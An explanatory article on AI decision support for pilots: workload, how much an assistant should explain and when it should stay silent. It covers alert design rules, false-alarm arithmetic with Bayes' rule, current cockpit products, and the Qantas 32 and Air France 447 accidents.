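# AI decision support for pilots: how much to explain, and when to stay silent

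## Pilots, workload and the assistants in the cockpit

A cockpit assistant is a system that gives a pilot information, warnings or advice for a decision the pilot still makes. Airliners have carried some of the simplest, alarms that warn of approaching ground, since the 1970s. Newer assistants use artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, to suggest an airport, write out a controller's instructions or find a glider in a camera image. They are difficult to design because the aircraft keeps moving while the pilot reads, and pilots tend to have the least time to take in advice when they most need it.

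### One flight, two pilots

Airlines divide the work of a two-pilot crew by role. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring handles the radio, reads checklists aloud, watches the instruments and the other pilot, and speaks up about problems such as a wrong altitude or a missed step. The roles don't depend on rank, and crews commonly swap them for the return flight.

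Their workload, meaning the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks take up, rises and falls over the three hours or so. It is high during take-off. The pilot monitoring calls out the speeds, including the one above which the crew must take off even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. The crew then raises the landing gear and flaps and changes radio frequency, heading and altitude. In the cruise, the work is mostly fuel checks, weather reports and occasional radio calls, and boredom is more likely to be a problem than overload. Workload rises again in the descent, when the crew has to plan the approach, slow the aircraft, follow a series of instructions from controllers and finish the landing checks. To limit distraction in the busy phases, US regulations already bar airline crews from inessential activities and conversation during taxi, take-off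 and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise.

Now suppose that the left engine fails over western France, at 37,000 feet. The pilot flying increases thrust on the good engine, counters the swing towards the dead one and begins a descent, because one engine cannot hold a loaded airliner that high. The pilot monitoring reads out the failure messages and starts the checklist. Some steps, such as cutting off the fuel, are hard to undo, so one pilot touches the switch and waits for the other to confirm that it belongs to the failed engine. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the working engine and crashed near Kegworth, in England, and 47 people died.

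Meanwhile, a controller has to move the traffic below, the cabin crew has to prepare, and somebody has to choose an airport by comparing weather, runway length, braking conditions, terrain and distance. Flight instructors teach pilots to "aviate, navigate, communicate", in that order, so keeping the aircraft under control has to come before any message from an assistant. A spoken message competes for attention with the controller, the other pilot and the warning chimes, while a written one draws the eyes away from the flight instruments.

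A pilot alone in a single-engine aircraft has fewer systems to manage but far less time. In an article on a ForeFlight product, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a US trade body, says that a pilot whose engine fails must hold the best gliding speed, run the checklist, look for the fault, make the radio call and find somewhere to land, all at once. This can cause "decision paralysis due to task oversaturation" (NBAA, 2026). Katelyn Matteson, a pilot and a vice president at ForeFlight, says in the article that "the clock starts immediately and it doesn't stop". She was promoting the product, but few pilots would dispute her description.

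In *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, Würfel, Djartov and colleagues interviewed airline pilots and studied videos of simulated emergencies before designing an assistant. The pilots wanted support during high-workload events, above all with decisions, and particularly when they suddenly had to choose another airport. The interviews cannot establish whether a crew with a failed engine would have the attention to use that support.

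### Workload, awareness and trust

Researchers usually measure workload by asking people about it afterwards. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. A pilot rates a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and performance (where 0 means perfect and 100 means failure). In the full version the pilot also goes through all fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks, each time, the one that added more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight *w*, its rating is *r*, and the score is

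(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Suppose the pilot monitoring in the engine failure rates mental demand at 80 (weight 5), time pressure at 90 (weight 4), effort at 70 (weight 3), performance at 40 (weight 2), frustration at 50 (weight 1) and physical demand at 20 (weight 0). The weighted ratings add up to 1,100, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 73. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 58. Scores from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same version. The questionnaire also gives one score for the whole task, so it cannot show when the pilot ran out of capacity.

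Situation awareness is distinct from workload. It means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot may know that the left engine has stopped, that the aircraft cannot hold its altitude and that it will be past Bordeaux in a few minutes. Experimenters often test situation awareness by freezing the simulator, blanking the displays and asking the pilot questions. An assistant can reduce both workload and situation awareness. A pilot who accepts a suggested airport without looking at the alternatives has less work to do, but is poorly prepared if the weather there deteriorates.

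Overreliance is following an assistant when doing so makes the decision worse. The remedy is trust calibration, which means matching one's trust to how reliable the assistant is in the present situation rather than on average. Software that ranks airports well on a clear day may do it badly when ice covers the wings. Calibration gets harder after a long run of success. AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) quotes Matt Liotta of the charter company FlyExclusive, who told a conference in November 2026 that people double-check an AI's answers at first and then "get a little bit lazy because it's always right", until somebody else finds the error. His remark is an anecdote about office work rather than a measurement of pilots, but the same mechanism applies in a cockpit.

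### Alerts, hints, recommendations and explanations

Back over France, an assistant could help the crew with four sorts of message. The airports are real and the conditions invented.

| Message | What the crew sees or hears | What the crew still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A chime and the words "left engine failure" | Work out the consequences and respond |
| Hint | A "wet runway" marker beside Bordeaux in a list of airports | Weigh that fact with the others and choose |
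| Recommendation | "Divert to Toulouse" | Accept or reject a complete decision |
| Explanation | "Toulouse is farther, but its runway is dry and leaves more room to stop" | Check the reasoning against what they know |

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned one. When a crew has to divert, a recommendation could save them the most work, but it also removes them furthest from the facts. A hint leaves them to compare the options themselves. Experiments can test which serves pilots better, and researchers have tried both with 32 pilots.

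Explanations vary in depth, or how much detail they give. The sentence about Toulouse is shallow. A deeper version would list the landing distance at each airport, and an even deeper one would add the wind, the assumed braking and the age of the weather report. Any of the four can also arrive unsolicited. Alerts nearly always do, which makes them useful for problems nobody has spotted but irritating when they are false, as alerts about rare dangers often are.

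### Three questions about the same few seconds

How detailed should an explanation be? How can a pilot notice that the advice has become less accurate than normal, whether or not the system reports a fault? When should an assistant stay silent?

Answering one of these questions well can make another harder to answer. Detail is one of the few things that let a crew catch bad advice. If the explanation for recommending Toulouse includes a weather report three hours old, the crew can discount the recommendation, but the word "Toulouse" alone gives them nothing to check. NBAA (2025) reported that Honeywell, the cockpit electronics maker, wants a pilot to understand why its AI suggests an action and then check that the action makes sense. That policy is sound, but reading an explanation takes time. An adult reading without interruption manages about 240 words a minute, so a 60-word explanation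 takes 15 seconds. A light aircraft gliding down from 3,000 feet at 750 feet a minute has four minutes left in the air. The explanation would use up a sixteenth of that time or more, since a pilot in a glide would read more slowly.

Silence saves those seconds, but a pilot cannot tell whether a silent assistant has nothing to report or has stopped working. A fault message would remove the doubt, but it would also be another unsolicited message.

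### What exists in late 2026

Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related products for the cockpit. These companies have announced much more than is available to pilots. The approval a product has is more informative than the label "AI".

Smart Glide, from the avionics maker Garmin, helps pilots of single-engine aircraft respond to engine failures. AVweb's *Garmin Adds Smart Glide To G3X Touch, G5* reported its extension to more displays in certified aircraft. According to Garmin, the software works out gliding options in the background throughout the flight but shows its recommendation only after the pilot activates it, for instance with a dedicated button. It then recommends an airport, lists any alternatives, and can have a compatible autopilot hold the best gliding speed.

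Garmin's Autoland goes further and makes the decision itself. Its first real emergency was on 20 December 2025, over Colorado, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, reports the operator's account that the pilots put on oxygen masks, the system engaged as designed, and they chose to leave it in control. Autoland selected an airport and landed safely, but on the way it broadcast messages about pilot incapacitation, although both pilots were conscious. Early news reports repeated the false message. A reader commenting on the article objected that Autoland had kept the unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes over high mountains when there was lower ground to the west. That is one person's reconstruction, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation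 Administration, was still investigating.

No authority had approved a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation by October 2025, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. PilotEye uses a camera and neural networks to warn pilots of gliders, birds and other traffic that may not send out a signal. It had passed two of four certification audits. Its performance falls as visibility worsens. The manufacturer stresses that the networks stop learning before installation, so the same image always produces the same output. This repeatability helps regulators, but it also means that if the system misses a glider in an image, it will miss it every time it processes that image.

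Tablet software reaches pilots faster than built-in equipment because it does not need the same approval. ForeFlight, a widely used app for charts and flight planning, added an Emergency Glide Mode in April 2026. When the pilot taps a button, the app ranks the airports within gliding range by distance, runway length, wind and other factors. NBAA reports that if there are none, it marks flat ground, fields or roads. The company says an earlier version has saved lives, citing letters from customers. ForeFlight's *Emergency Glide Mode* (2026) tells pilots to enter their aircraft's best glide speed and glide ratio themselves, so a typing error made before the flight could cause the app to show an airport as within range when it is not.

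Like Smart Glide, the ForeFlight mode gives advice only when the pilot asks for it. Staying silent until then works for an engine failure in a single-engine aircraft because the pilot will notice it, but it would not help with a danger the pilot had not noticed.

ForeFlight's next AI feature will turn controllers' radio calls into text on the iPad, using a model that the aircraft developer Archer trained on more than 100,000 hours of radio traffic. According to AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026), the two companies say that when a transmission holds four or more instructions, pilots make errors in over 25% of their readbacks (repeating instructions to confirm them). An accurate transcript would help there, but the companies have released no accuracy figures and are still testing on recordings, according to Ryan (2026), in *ForeFlight to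 Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*. For comparison, Ryan cites separate work at Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, where researchers cut the share of wrong words from about 80% to under 15%. At 15%, a ten-word clearance would contain one or two errors on average. Liotta illustrated the danger by asking his audience, "If I said 'cleared for runway,' what number would you pick?" A person would decline to guess, he said, but an AI model will produce a number, and on the screen it would look just like the correct one.

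Research prototypes come closer to the assistant in the diversion example. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025), from the German aerospace centre DLR, describes how the European DARWIN project flew what it calls a digital co-pilot with crews in simulated emergencies. Pilots have tried another prototype, AIR-DA, in a simulator, going through three flight situations once with it and once without. Among other things, the researchers wanted to know how much pilots must be told about the AI before they trust it, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have flown an assistant meant to get information to pilots quickly in an emergency. When Beach (2026) wrote about the flights for the university, the assistant's developers were still analysing the results and were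 already building a version that talks. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI helps crews compare options and see what is uncertain. It was one of ten finalists in a competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is also drafting rules for such systems. The company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

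The big manufacturers are more cautious than the headlines suggest. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral on 28 May 2026, and the work under way or envisaged is mostly on technical documents, engineering and defence. For aircraft in flight, Airbus (2026) mentions only "exploring" on-board models, with automatic object recognition as the example. An Airbus specialist has since named pilot assistance among the early applications, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. Euronews' *Airbus at Vivatech* (2026) reported that Airbus is using a separate demonstrator, Optimate, to test radar, laser sensors, cameras and AI for detecting obstacles.

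Much of the commercial interest comes from the prospect of flying with one pilot fewer. EASA studied two versions for large airliners, one with a single pilot throughout the flight and one with a single pilot at the controls only during the cruise. In June 2025 it concluded that such operations would first require more research and new technology, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reported. Current cockpits could not make up for the loss of cross-checking between pilots or deal adequately with a pilot who fell ill or drowsy, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). In the business jet market, the US manufacturer SyberJet announced in October 2026 an AI assistant called SyberPilot for a cockpit designed around one pilot. The company plans to flight-test the new cockpit in 2027 and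 have the first jet certified in 2032, according to Ryan's *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (2026).

An assistant for that cockpit would have to speak up without being asked, unlike Smart Glide, which waits for a button press. A good pilot monitoring mentions what the pilot flying has missed and otherwise stays quiet.

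## Cockpit warnings: false alarms, too many messages and a warning that stopped

Designers of cockpit alarms had to decide when to interrupt a pilot long before anyone proposed an AI co-pilot. They settled on ranking alerts by urgency and holding back the minor ones while the crew is busy. This works well for a single fault on an ordinary day, but it has sometimes failed when the hazard was rare, dozens of faults occurred at once, or sensors stopped working.

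### Ranks, colours and suppressed alerts

US design rules for large aircraft are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), and the European ones are in EASA's Certification Specifications (CS). Paragraph 25.1322 of each covers alerts to the crew. The first US version took effect in 1977 and prescribed separate coloured lights. A committee of regulators and industry began the revision in 2002, according to a later Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) working paper. By the time the FAA replaced the rule in 2010, manufacturers were combining lights, sounds, vibration and text. EASA published its counterpart in June 2011.

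The rule reproduced in FAA (2022) sorts alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories by how soon the crew must notice and respond. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a circular on how to comply, ranks time-critical warnings above other warnings.

| Rank | What the crew has to do | Colour | How it gets attention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical warning | React at once, without looking elsewhere for the cause | Red | Its own voice message or tone, plus a display in front of each pilot | "Pull up" near terrain |
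| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red | At least two senses, such as a light and a bell | Engine fire |
| Caution | Notice immediately, respond afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two senses | Nearby traffic that may become a threat |
| Advisory | Be aware, and perhaps respond later | Any except red and green | Usually a display alone | Oil temperature drifting towards its limit |

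Sound is the most limited way to alert pilots. Under the circular, only one spoken or sounded alert should play at a time, and a more urgent one should interrupt it if a delay would matter. The circular also reports that studies generally put the useful number of distinct tones below ten. Designers can also merge messages. When an engine stops, its generator, hydraulic pump and compressed air supply stop too, so a single "engine shutdown" message can replace four or five separate ones.

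Cockpit systems delay other alerts until a better moment. The circular recommends an inhibit, logic that prevents an alert from appearing, wherever the distraction or the crew's response could cause a hazard. For instance, a message about a minor electrical fault late in the take-off run could prompt a pilot to brake when too little runway remains. The Airbus A380's computers divide a flight into 12 phases, from when someone switches on electrical power until five minutes after the last engine stops, and suppress many messages during take-off and the first part of the climb. Because suppressing alerts can also be risky, the manufacturer must show that delaying them does not reduce safety. If a pilot switches off an alert by hand, the cockpit should show clearly that it is off.

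Under paragraph (d) of the rule, the alerting function "must be designed to minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts". Pilots must be able to acknowledge and silence each warning or caution, unless it has to be continuous, and the display must remove an alert once the condition has ended. There must also be a way to silence an alarm that has failed. The circular adds that this control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could use it by reflex, and that pulling circuit breakers is not an acceptable main method.

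The FAA uses "false alert" more narrowly than most researchers use "false alarm". It means an alert caused by a failure in the alerting system, including its sensor. If the equipment works as designed but sounds when nobody needs it, the FAA calls that a nuisance alert. Unneeded alerts from a terrain alarm with an oversensitive threshold are thus nuisance alerts to the FAA, though a psychology experiment would count them as false alarms. The FAA warns in its circular that frequent unwanted alerts of either kind add to workload, reduce trust and may lead a crew to ignore a real one. Its rule sets no maximum rate for them, so the manufacturer and regulator have to judge what is tolerable for each system.

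### How ground-proximity warnings lost pilots' trust

The FAA had seen this loss of trust in a system it had made mandatory. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had control of the aircraft but did not know how close the ground was. The FAA then ordered US airlines to fit a ground-proximity warning system, which the engineer Donald Bateman had been developing since the late 1960s.

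The equipment relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it by timing a radio echo. A computer checked how fast that height was shrinking, how fast the aircraft was descending, and whether the crew had lowered the landing gear and flaps. Because the equipment could not detect terrain ahead, an aircraft crossing a hill on a safe approach could produce the same readings as one about to hit the hill, and a crew flying towards a cliff got almost no warning. The system also had to stay silent during normal landings, so an aircraft descending steadily with its gear and flaps down could reach the ground short of the runway without setting off the alarm.

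Early ground-proximity warning units often sounded on normal approaches. Many pilots learned to check the instruments first and pull up only if something else looked wrong, which used up the few seconds they had to react. In November 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 approached Madrid off course and too low. The ground-proximity warning sounded, but the crew did not carry out the prescribed pull-up, and 181 people died. Investigators listed the missed pull-up alongside navigation errors and poor teamwork, so distrust of the alarm is at most part of the explanation.

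Manufacturers first adjusted the thresholds and added spoken messages that named the problem, such as "sink rate" or "too low, gear". In the mid-1990s, Bateman's team made a larger change by adding a terrain database. Flying's *Don't Mute Aural TAWS Alerts, FAA Warns Pilots* describes how modern terrain awareness and warning systems, or TAWS, compare the aircraft's GPS position, speed and direction with stored data on terrain and obstacles. A typical system gives a caution about a minute before a predicted impact and a warning about half a minute before. When an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, its older equipment had sounded only about 12 seconds before impact.

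The redesign also added a coloured map that shows high ground before any alarm sounds, so a crew that hears "terrain, terrain" can check which mountain the system has detected. Accidents in which a working jet flies into the ground have fallen significantly since the first systems appeared in the 1970s, according to AIN (2023). Navigation, training and air traffic control also improved over that period, so the decline is not due to the alarms alone.

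Nuisance alerts remain a problem for pilots who have good reasons to fly low. A sightseeing pilot following a valley may be below the alerting height for most of the trip. Many such pilots mute the alarm, and in 2023 the FAA issued a notice warning them against it. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Says Don't Mute TAWS Alerts* describes a 2015 crash in Alaska in which a DHC-3 Otter flew into worsening weather and hit a mountainside, killing the pilot and eight passengers. The weather and the decision to continue contributed to the crash, but the pilot had also muted the terrain alerts, so no alarm sounded as the plane approached the mountain.

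### Why most alerts about a rare hazard are false

Better sensors reduce false alarms, but they run into an arithmetical difficulty when the hazard is very rare. Let *H* mean that the hazard is present on an approach and *A* that the alarm sounds. The alarm can sound in two ways. Either the hazard is there and the system detects it, which happens with probability P(*A* | *H*) × P(*H*), or the hazard is absent and the system is wrong, which happens with probability P(*A* | not *H*) × P(not *H*). The chance that an alert is true is the first of these divided by the total, which is Bayes' rule:

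P(*H* | *A*) = P(*A* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*A* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*A* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

Take an invented system for a hazard that occurs on one approach in 10,000. It detects the hazard 99.9% of the time and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of safe approaches. Then

P(*H* | *A*) = (0.999 × 0.0001) / (0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09.

Only about 9% of the alerts are true. In a million approaches, the hazard occurs 100 times, and the system detects it nearly every time. The system also gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the 999,900 safe approaches, or about 1,000 times. Crews therefore hear about 1,100 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year would get a false alarm about once every two and a half years and meet the real hazard about once every 25 years.

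Reducing false alarms improves the result much more than raising detection to 100%, which barely changes it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a million approaches produce about 100 false alerts and 100 true ones, so half are true. For nine in ten alerts to be true, the system could give only about one false alarm in 90,000 safe approaches. Designers can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the alarm then comes later or misses more real cases.

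A 9% chance of hitting a mountain is still a good reason to climb, because an unnecessary climb uses fuel and takes a few minutes, while ignoring a true alert may kill everyone on board. Comparing the harm from each mistake also leads to a general rule for when an assistant should interrupt. The calculation treats all approaches as alike, but real false alarms tend to cluster at particular airports. A crew that has heard the same alarm over the same hill ten times has some reason to doubt it there, but it is dangerous if they also start doubting alarms at other airports.

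Suppose the crew has a second source of evidence that has the same error rates as the alarm but makes its errors independently. If both indicate the hazard, the chance that it is real rises from 9% to about 99%. This is the strongest argument for attaching an explanation to an alert, provided the explanation contains something the pilot can check elsewhere. If the alarm and the explanation depend on the same faulty sensor, their agreement is almost no further evidence that the hazard is real.

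Bayes' rule applies to silence as well. Before the crew takes the silence into account, the chance that an approach contains the hazard is one in 10,000. If the invented system is working and stays silent, the chance falls to about one in ten million, so pilots are right to be reassured. If the system has switched itself off, the chance stays at one in 10,000, because the system would be silent whether or not the hazard was there.

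### What false alarms and misses do to people

People adjust to how reliable an alarm is, even without working through Bayes' rule. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms that varied in how often they were true. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. A pilot who did the same with the invented terrain system would ignore about nine alerts in ten.

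*Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Joachim Meyer, 2001) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is quiet. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance, because people stop believing the alarm, and missed hazards to reduce reliance, because people start checking the instruments themselves. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this with people who flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system faults. Participants paid more attention to the raw readings and less to their other tasks when the aid was prone to misses, and they responded more slowly to its alerts when it was prone to false alarms.

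Compliance and reliance turned out not to be fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 undergraduates to keep a moving cursor on target while an aid helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they did more harm to overall performance. One plausible reason is that people notice every false alarm but may never learn about a miss. Repeated false alarms can therefore also lead users to stop trusting that the aid's silence means nothing is wrong.

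These were students doing laboratory tasks, where faults were far more frequent than in an airliner. The opposite problem, trusting silence too much, may be more serious on a real flight. *New cockpit warning and alert systems*, a catalogue of possible hazards from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, lists both problems for a proposed system that would monitor whether aircraft keep to their assigned paths. Crews might ignore a true alert after too many false ones, or miss a deviation because no alert came. The catalogue does not measure how likely these problems are.

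Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its effect on performance. On that line, people did worse on average with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, which suggests that busy people kept depending on a poor aid because they lacked the capacity to do the job themselves.

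The widely quoted 70% figure is a poor design target for cockpit alarms. "Reliability" here means the share of judgements that are correct, which is a poor guide to an alarm's usefulness when the hazard is rare. The invented terrain system is correct on 99.9% of approaches, yet 91% of its alerts are false. A system that never sounded would be correct on 99.99% of approaches but useless. The figure also combines misses with false alarms, although Dixon and his colleagues had found that the two affect people differently.

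The break-even point must also depend on how well the person can manage alone. A pilot can often spot a wrong flap setting unaided but cannot see a mountain inside a cloud. A mediocre terrain alarm could be worth having even if an equally mediocre flap alarm would only get in the way. Wickens and Dixon's break-even line is an average over many laboratory tasks, so it supports the more modest conclusion that a bad aid can do active harm, especially when its user is busy.

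Field evidence from air traffic controllers is more encouraging. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that controllers received about aircraft on converging paths, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted late. They could see both aircraft on a screen and judge the danger for themselves, and had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared. This suggests that people tolerate many false alarms when they have a good way to check them. The result may not apply directly to the cockpit, because a pilot in cloud may have no such view.

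### Qantas 32: fifty minutes of messages

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, at 7,000 feet, the crew heard two bangs. A turbine disc in the inner left engine had burst, and the fragments had cut through the wing, the fuel tanks and about 650 wires. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the official Australian investigation report, traces the burst to a fatigue crack in an oil pipe and the fire that followed. A machining error had left the pipe wall too thin. Several inspections at Rolls-Royce had missed such errors, and a later review underestimated them. The engine also behaved in a way its makers had not predicted, which let the loose disc spin faster until it burst.

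The A380's central alerting system, the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM), ranks faults, displays the checklist for the most important one and moves to the next when the crew has finished. The first message, for an overheating turbine, appeared at 02:01:08 UTC, followed by what the ATSB calls "a multitude" of others. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* gives a second-hand figure of more than 50. The message count understates the crew's work, because each message could bring a checklist of several steps, some of which both pilots had to confirm.

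The captain kept the autopilot engaged and flew the aircraft while the first officer worked through the messages. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they asked air traffic control to let them hold near the airport for about 30 minutes. They reached the end of the list at 02:37:31 and then spent about seven minutes reviewing what still worked. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes in total.

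Some correct alerts wasted the crew's attention. An advisory about low oil quantity in the failed engine kept returning, although the crew had already shut that engine down. Resetting the fuel-measuring system brought back fuel procedures that the crew had already completed. Early on, a fire warning appeared for one or two seconds, then gave way to the overheat message and restarted a 30-second monitoring period. When the first officer tried to discharge the fire extinguishers, no confirmation appeared, even after he repeated the procedure. The crew could not tell whether the extinguishers had failed or only the wiring that would have reported their discharge.

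The crew also questioned whether the alerting system was still working, because it showed problems in the yellow hydraulic system. The two engines on the right power that system, but all the known damage was on the left. The pilots checked the underlying readings on the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed them and decided that the messages were probably genuine. Airbus later confirmed that every message corresponded to a real condition. The detail on those pages let the pilots check a surprising alert, but doing so took time, which they fortunately had.

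Fuel was leaking from the left wing, and when ECAM displayed instructions to transfer more fuel, the crew declined because they did not trust the damaged pipes and valves. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. On the way, a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger showed him the leak on the picture from the tail camera. Looking at the wing and the camera picture gave the crew evidence that didn't depend on the sensors in the damaged fuel system.

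The pilots also had trouble with a landing calculator. They entered the aircraft's maximum permitted landing weight of 391 tonnes, the weather, the runway and nine failed systems. The software returned "no result" because it had calculated a stopping distance longer than the runway. They then entered the actual weight, about 41 tonnes more, and it calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. A heavier aircraft should need more runway, but the software added a safety allowance for each failed system when the weight was within the limit and only one allowance in total when it was above.

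The ATSB warned that a crew with only the first result might have stayed in the air to burn fuel or flown a damaged aircraft to a more distant airport. "No result" was too simple an answer to a complicated question, and a line showing that the software had applied its safety allowance nine times might have made the problem easier to spot. The aircraft landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst and stopped some 150 metres from the end of the runway. Nobody was hurt. Airbus later calculated that with maximum braking throughout, the aircraft could have stopped with 1,700 metres of runway left.

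Five pilots were in the cockpit that day because two check captains and a relief pilot had joined the usual crew of two. The extra three spoke to passengers, helped with the landing calculation and gathered information. The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have handled the emergency in much the same way, though they might have taken longer or dropped less essential tasks. That judgement is reasonable for an aircraft that could still fly, in good weather, near a long runway. In an uncontrolled fire, a list that took 50 minutes to work through would have been useless, however well the computer had ranked it.

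### Air France 447: the warning that stopped

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of oncoming air.

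*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, reconstructs what followed. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying took over by hand and raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. His colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings, asked him several times to descend, and read out the ECAM messages in a disorganised way. The left speed display recovered after 29 seconds. By then the loss of reliable speed data had changed how the flight controls worked, removing the protection that normally prevents an A330 from stalling.

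A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets it, exceeds a critical value. The airflow separates from the upper surface, the wing loses lift and the aircraft drops. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, even though the aircraft is already falling. The stall warning had sounded twice, briefly, just after the autopilot disconnected. At 02:10:51 it began again and continued for 54 seconds, with the words "stall, stall", a cricket-like sound and a warning light. The pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs.

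The warning then stopped while the stall was getting worse. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and its angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. The A330's computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable value. The stall warning cannot operate without a valid reading. The designers included this cut-off to prevent spurious warnings, in line with paragraph 25.1322, and in nearly all circumstances it would have been harmless.

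The measured airspeed was unreliable because pitot probes work properly only when air enters them more or less from the front, and on this aircraft it was now coming steeply from below. The final recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, the aircraft's actual airspeed was roughly 150 knots, far above the 60-knot cut-off. It was falling along a path about 45 degrees below the horizon with its nose pointing 16 degrees above it.

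About half a minute after the warning stopped, the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid again and the stall warning returned. Pushing the nose down was correct, but to the pilots it would have seemed to set off the warning, which had stopped while they held the nose up. The A330 did not show the angle of attack directly, so they had no simple reading to resolve the contradiction. Every valid angle recorded during the rest of the flight was above 35 degrees. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, and everyone on board died.

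Nobody can establish what the pilot took the returning alarm to mean, or whether it persuaded him to raise the nose again. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never referred to the stall warning, even when it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the warnings were false or mistook the shaking of a stalling aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. The second mistake would be understandable, since the BEA found that pilots regarded overspeed as a serious danger, partly because of training based on older aircraft, although modern wings make it much less hazardous.

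The BEA attributed the accident to a succession of events, not to the warning logic or any other single cause. The probes gave inconsistent speeds and the autopilot disconnected. The flying pilot's inputs destabilised the aircraft, and the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The pilot monitoring was late to notice the deviation from the flight path, and his colleague corrected it too little. Neither pilot recognised the approaching stall or diagnosed it once it had happened. The BEA traced these events partly to training that had given the pilots little practice in hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable speeds, and to probes whose problems with ice Airbus, Air France and EASA already knew about.

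The pilots also could not simply compare one display with another, because one bad measurement from a blocked probe affects several readings. The BEA gives the example of an A330 flying at 35,000 feet with a true airspeed of 461 knots, into a headwind of 30 knots. If ice makes the measured Mach number fall from 0.8 to 0.3, the computed true airspeed drops to 182 knots, the altitude reads about 300 feet low and the computed wind becomes a tailwind of 249 knots. A crew that looks for confirmation may therefore find only more results of the same error. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, three months earlier, a faulty altimeter had similarly given the automatic throttle a wrong reading.

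The cut-off would have silenced the warning whether or not the aircraft was stalled, so the silence did not show whether the stall had ended or the system could no longer detect one. But after 54 seconds of continuous warning, a listener could reasonably expect silence to mean that the danger had passed, because that is when a working alarm stops.

Flying reported that the BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. Current US and European design rules (paragraph 25.207(c)) require a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen back to about the value at which the warning started. This favours a persistent alarm over a quiet cockpit when stopping the alarm would be most dangerous. Designers still have to keep the warning going when the sensors can no longer measure the angle reliably.

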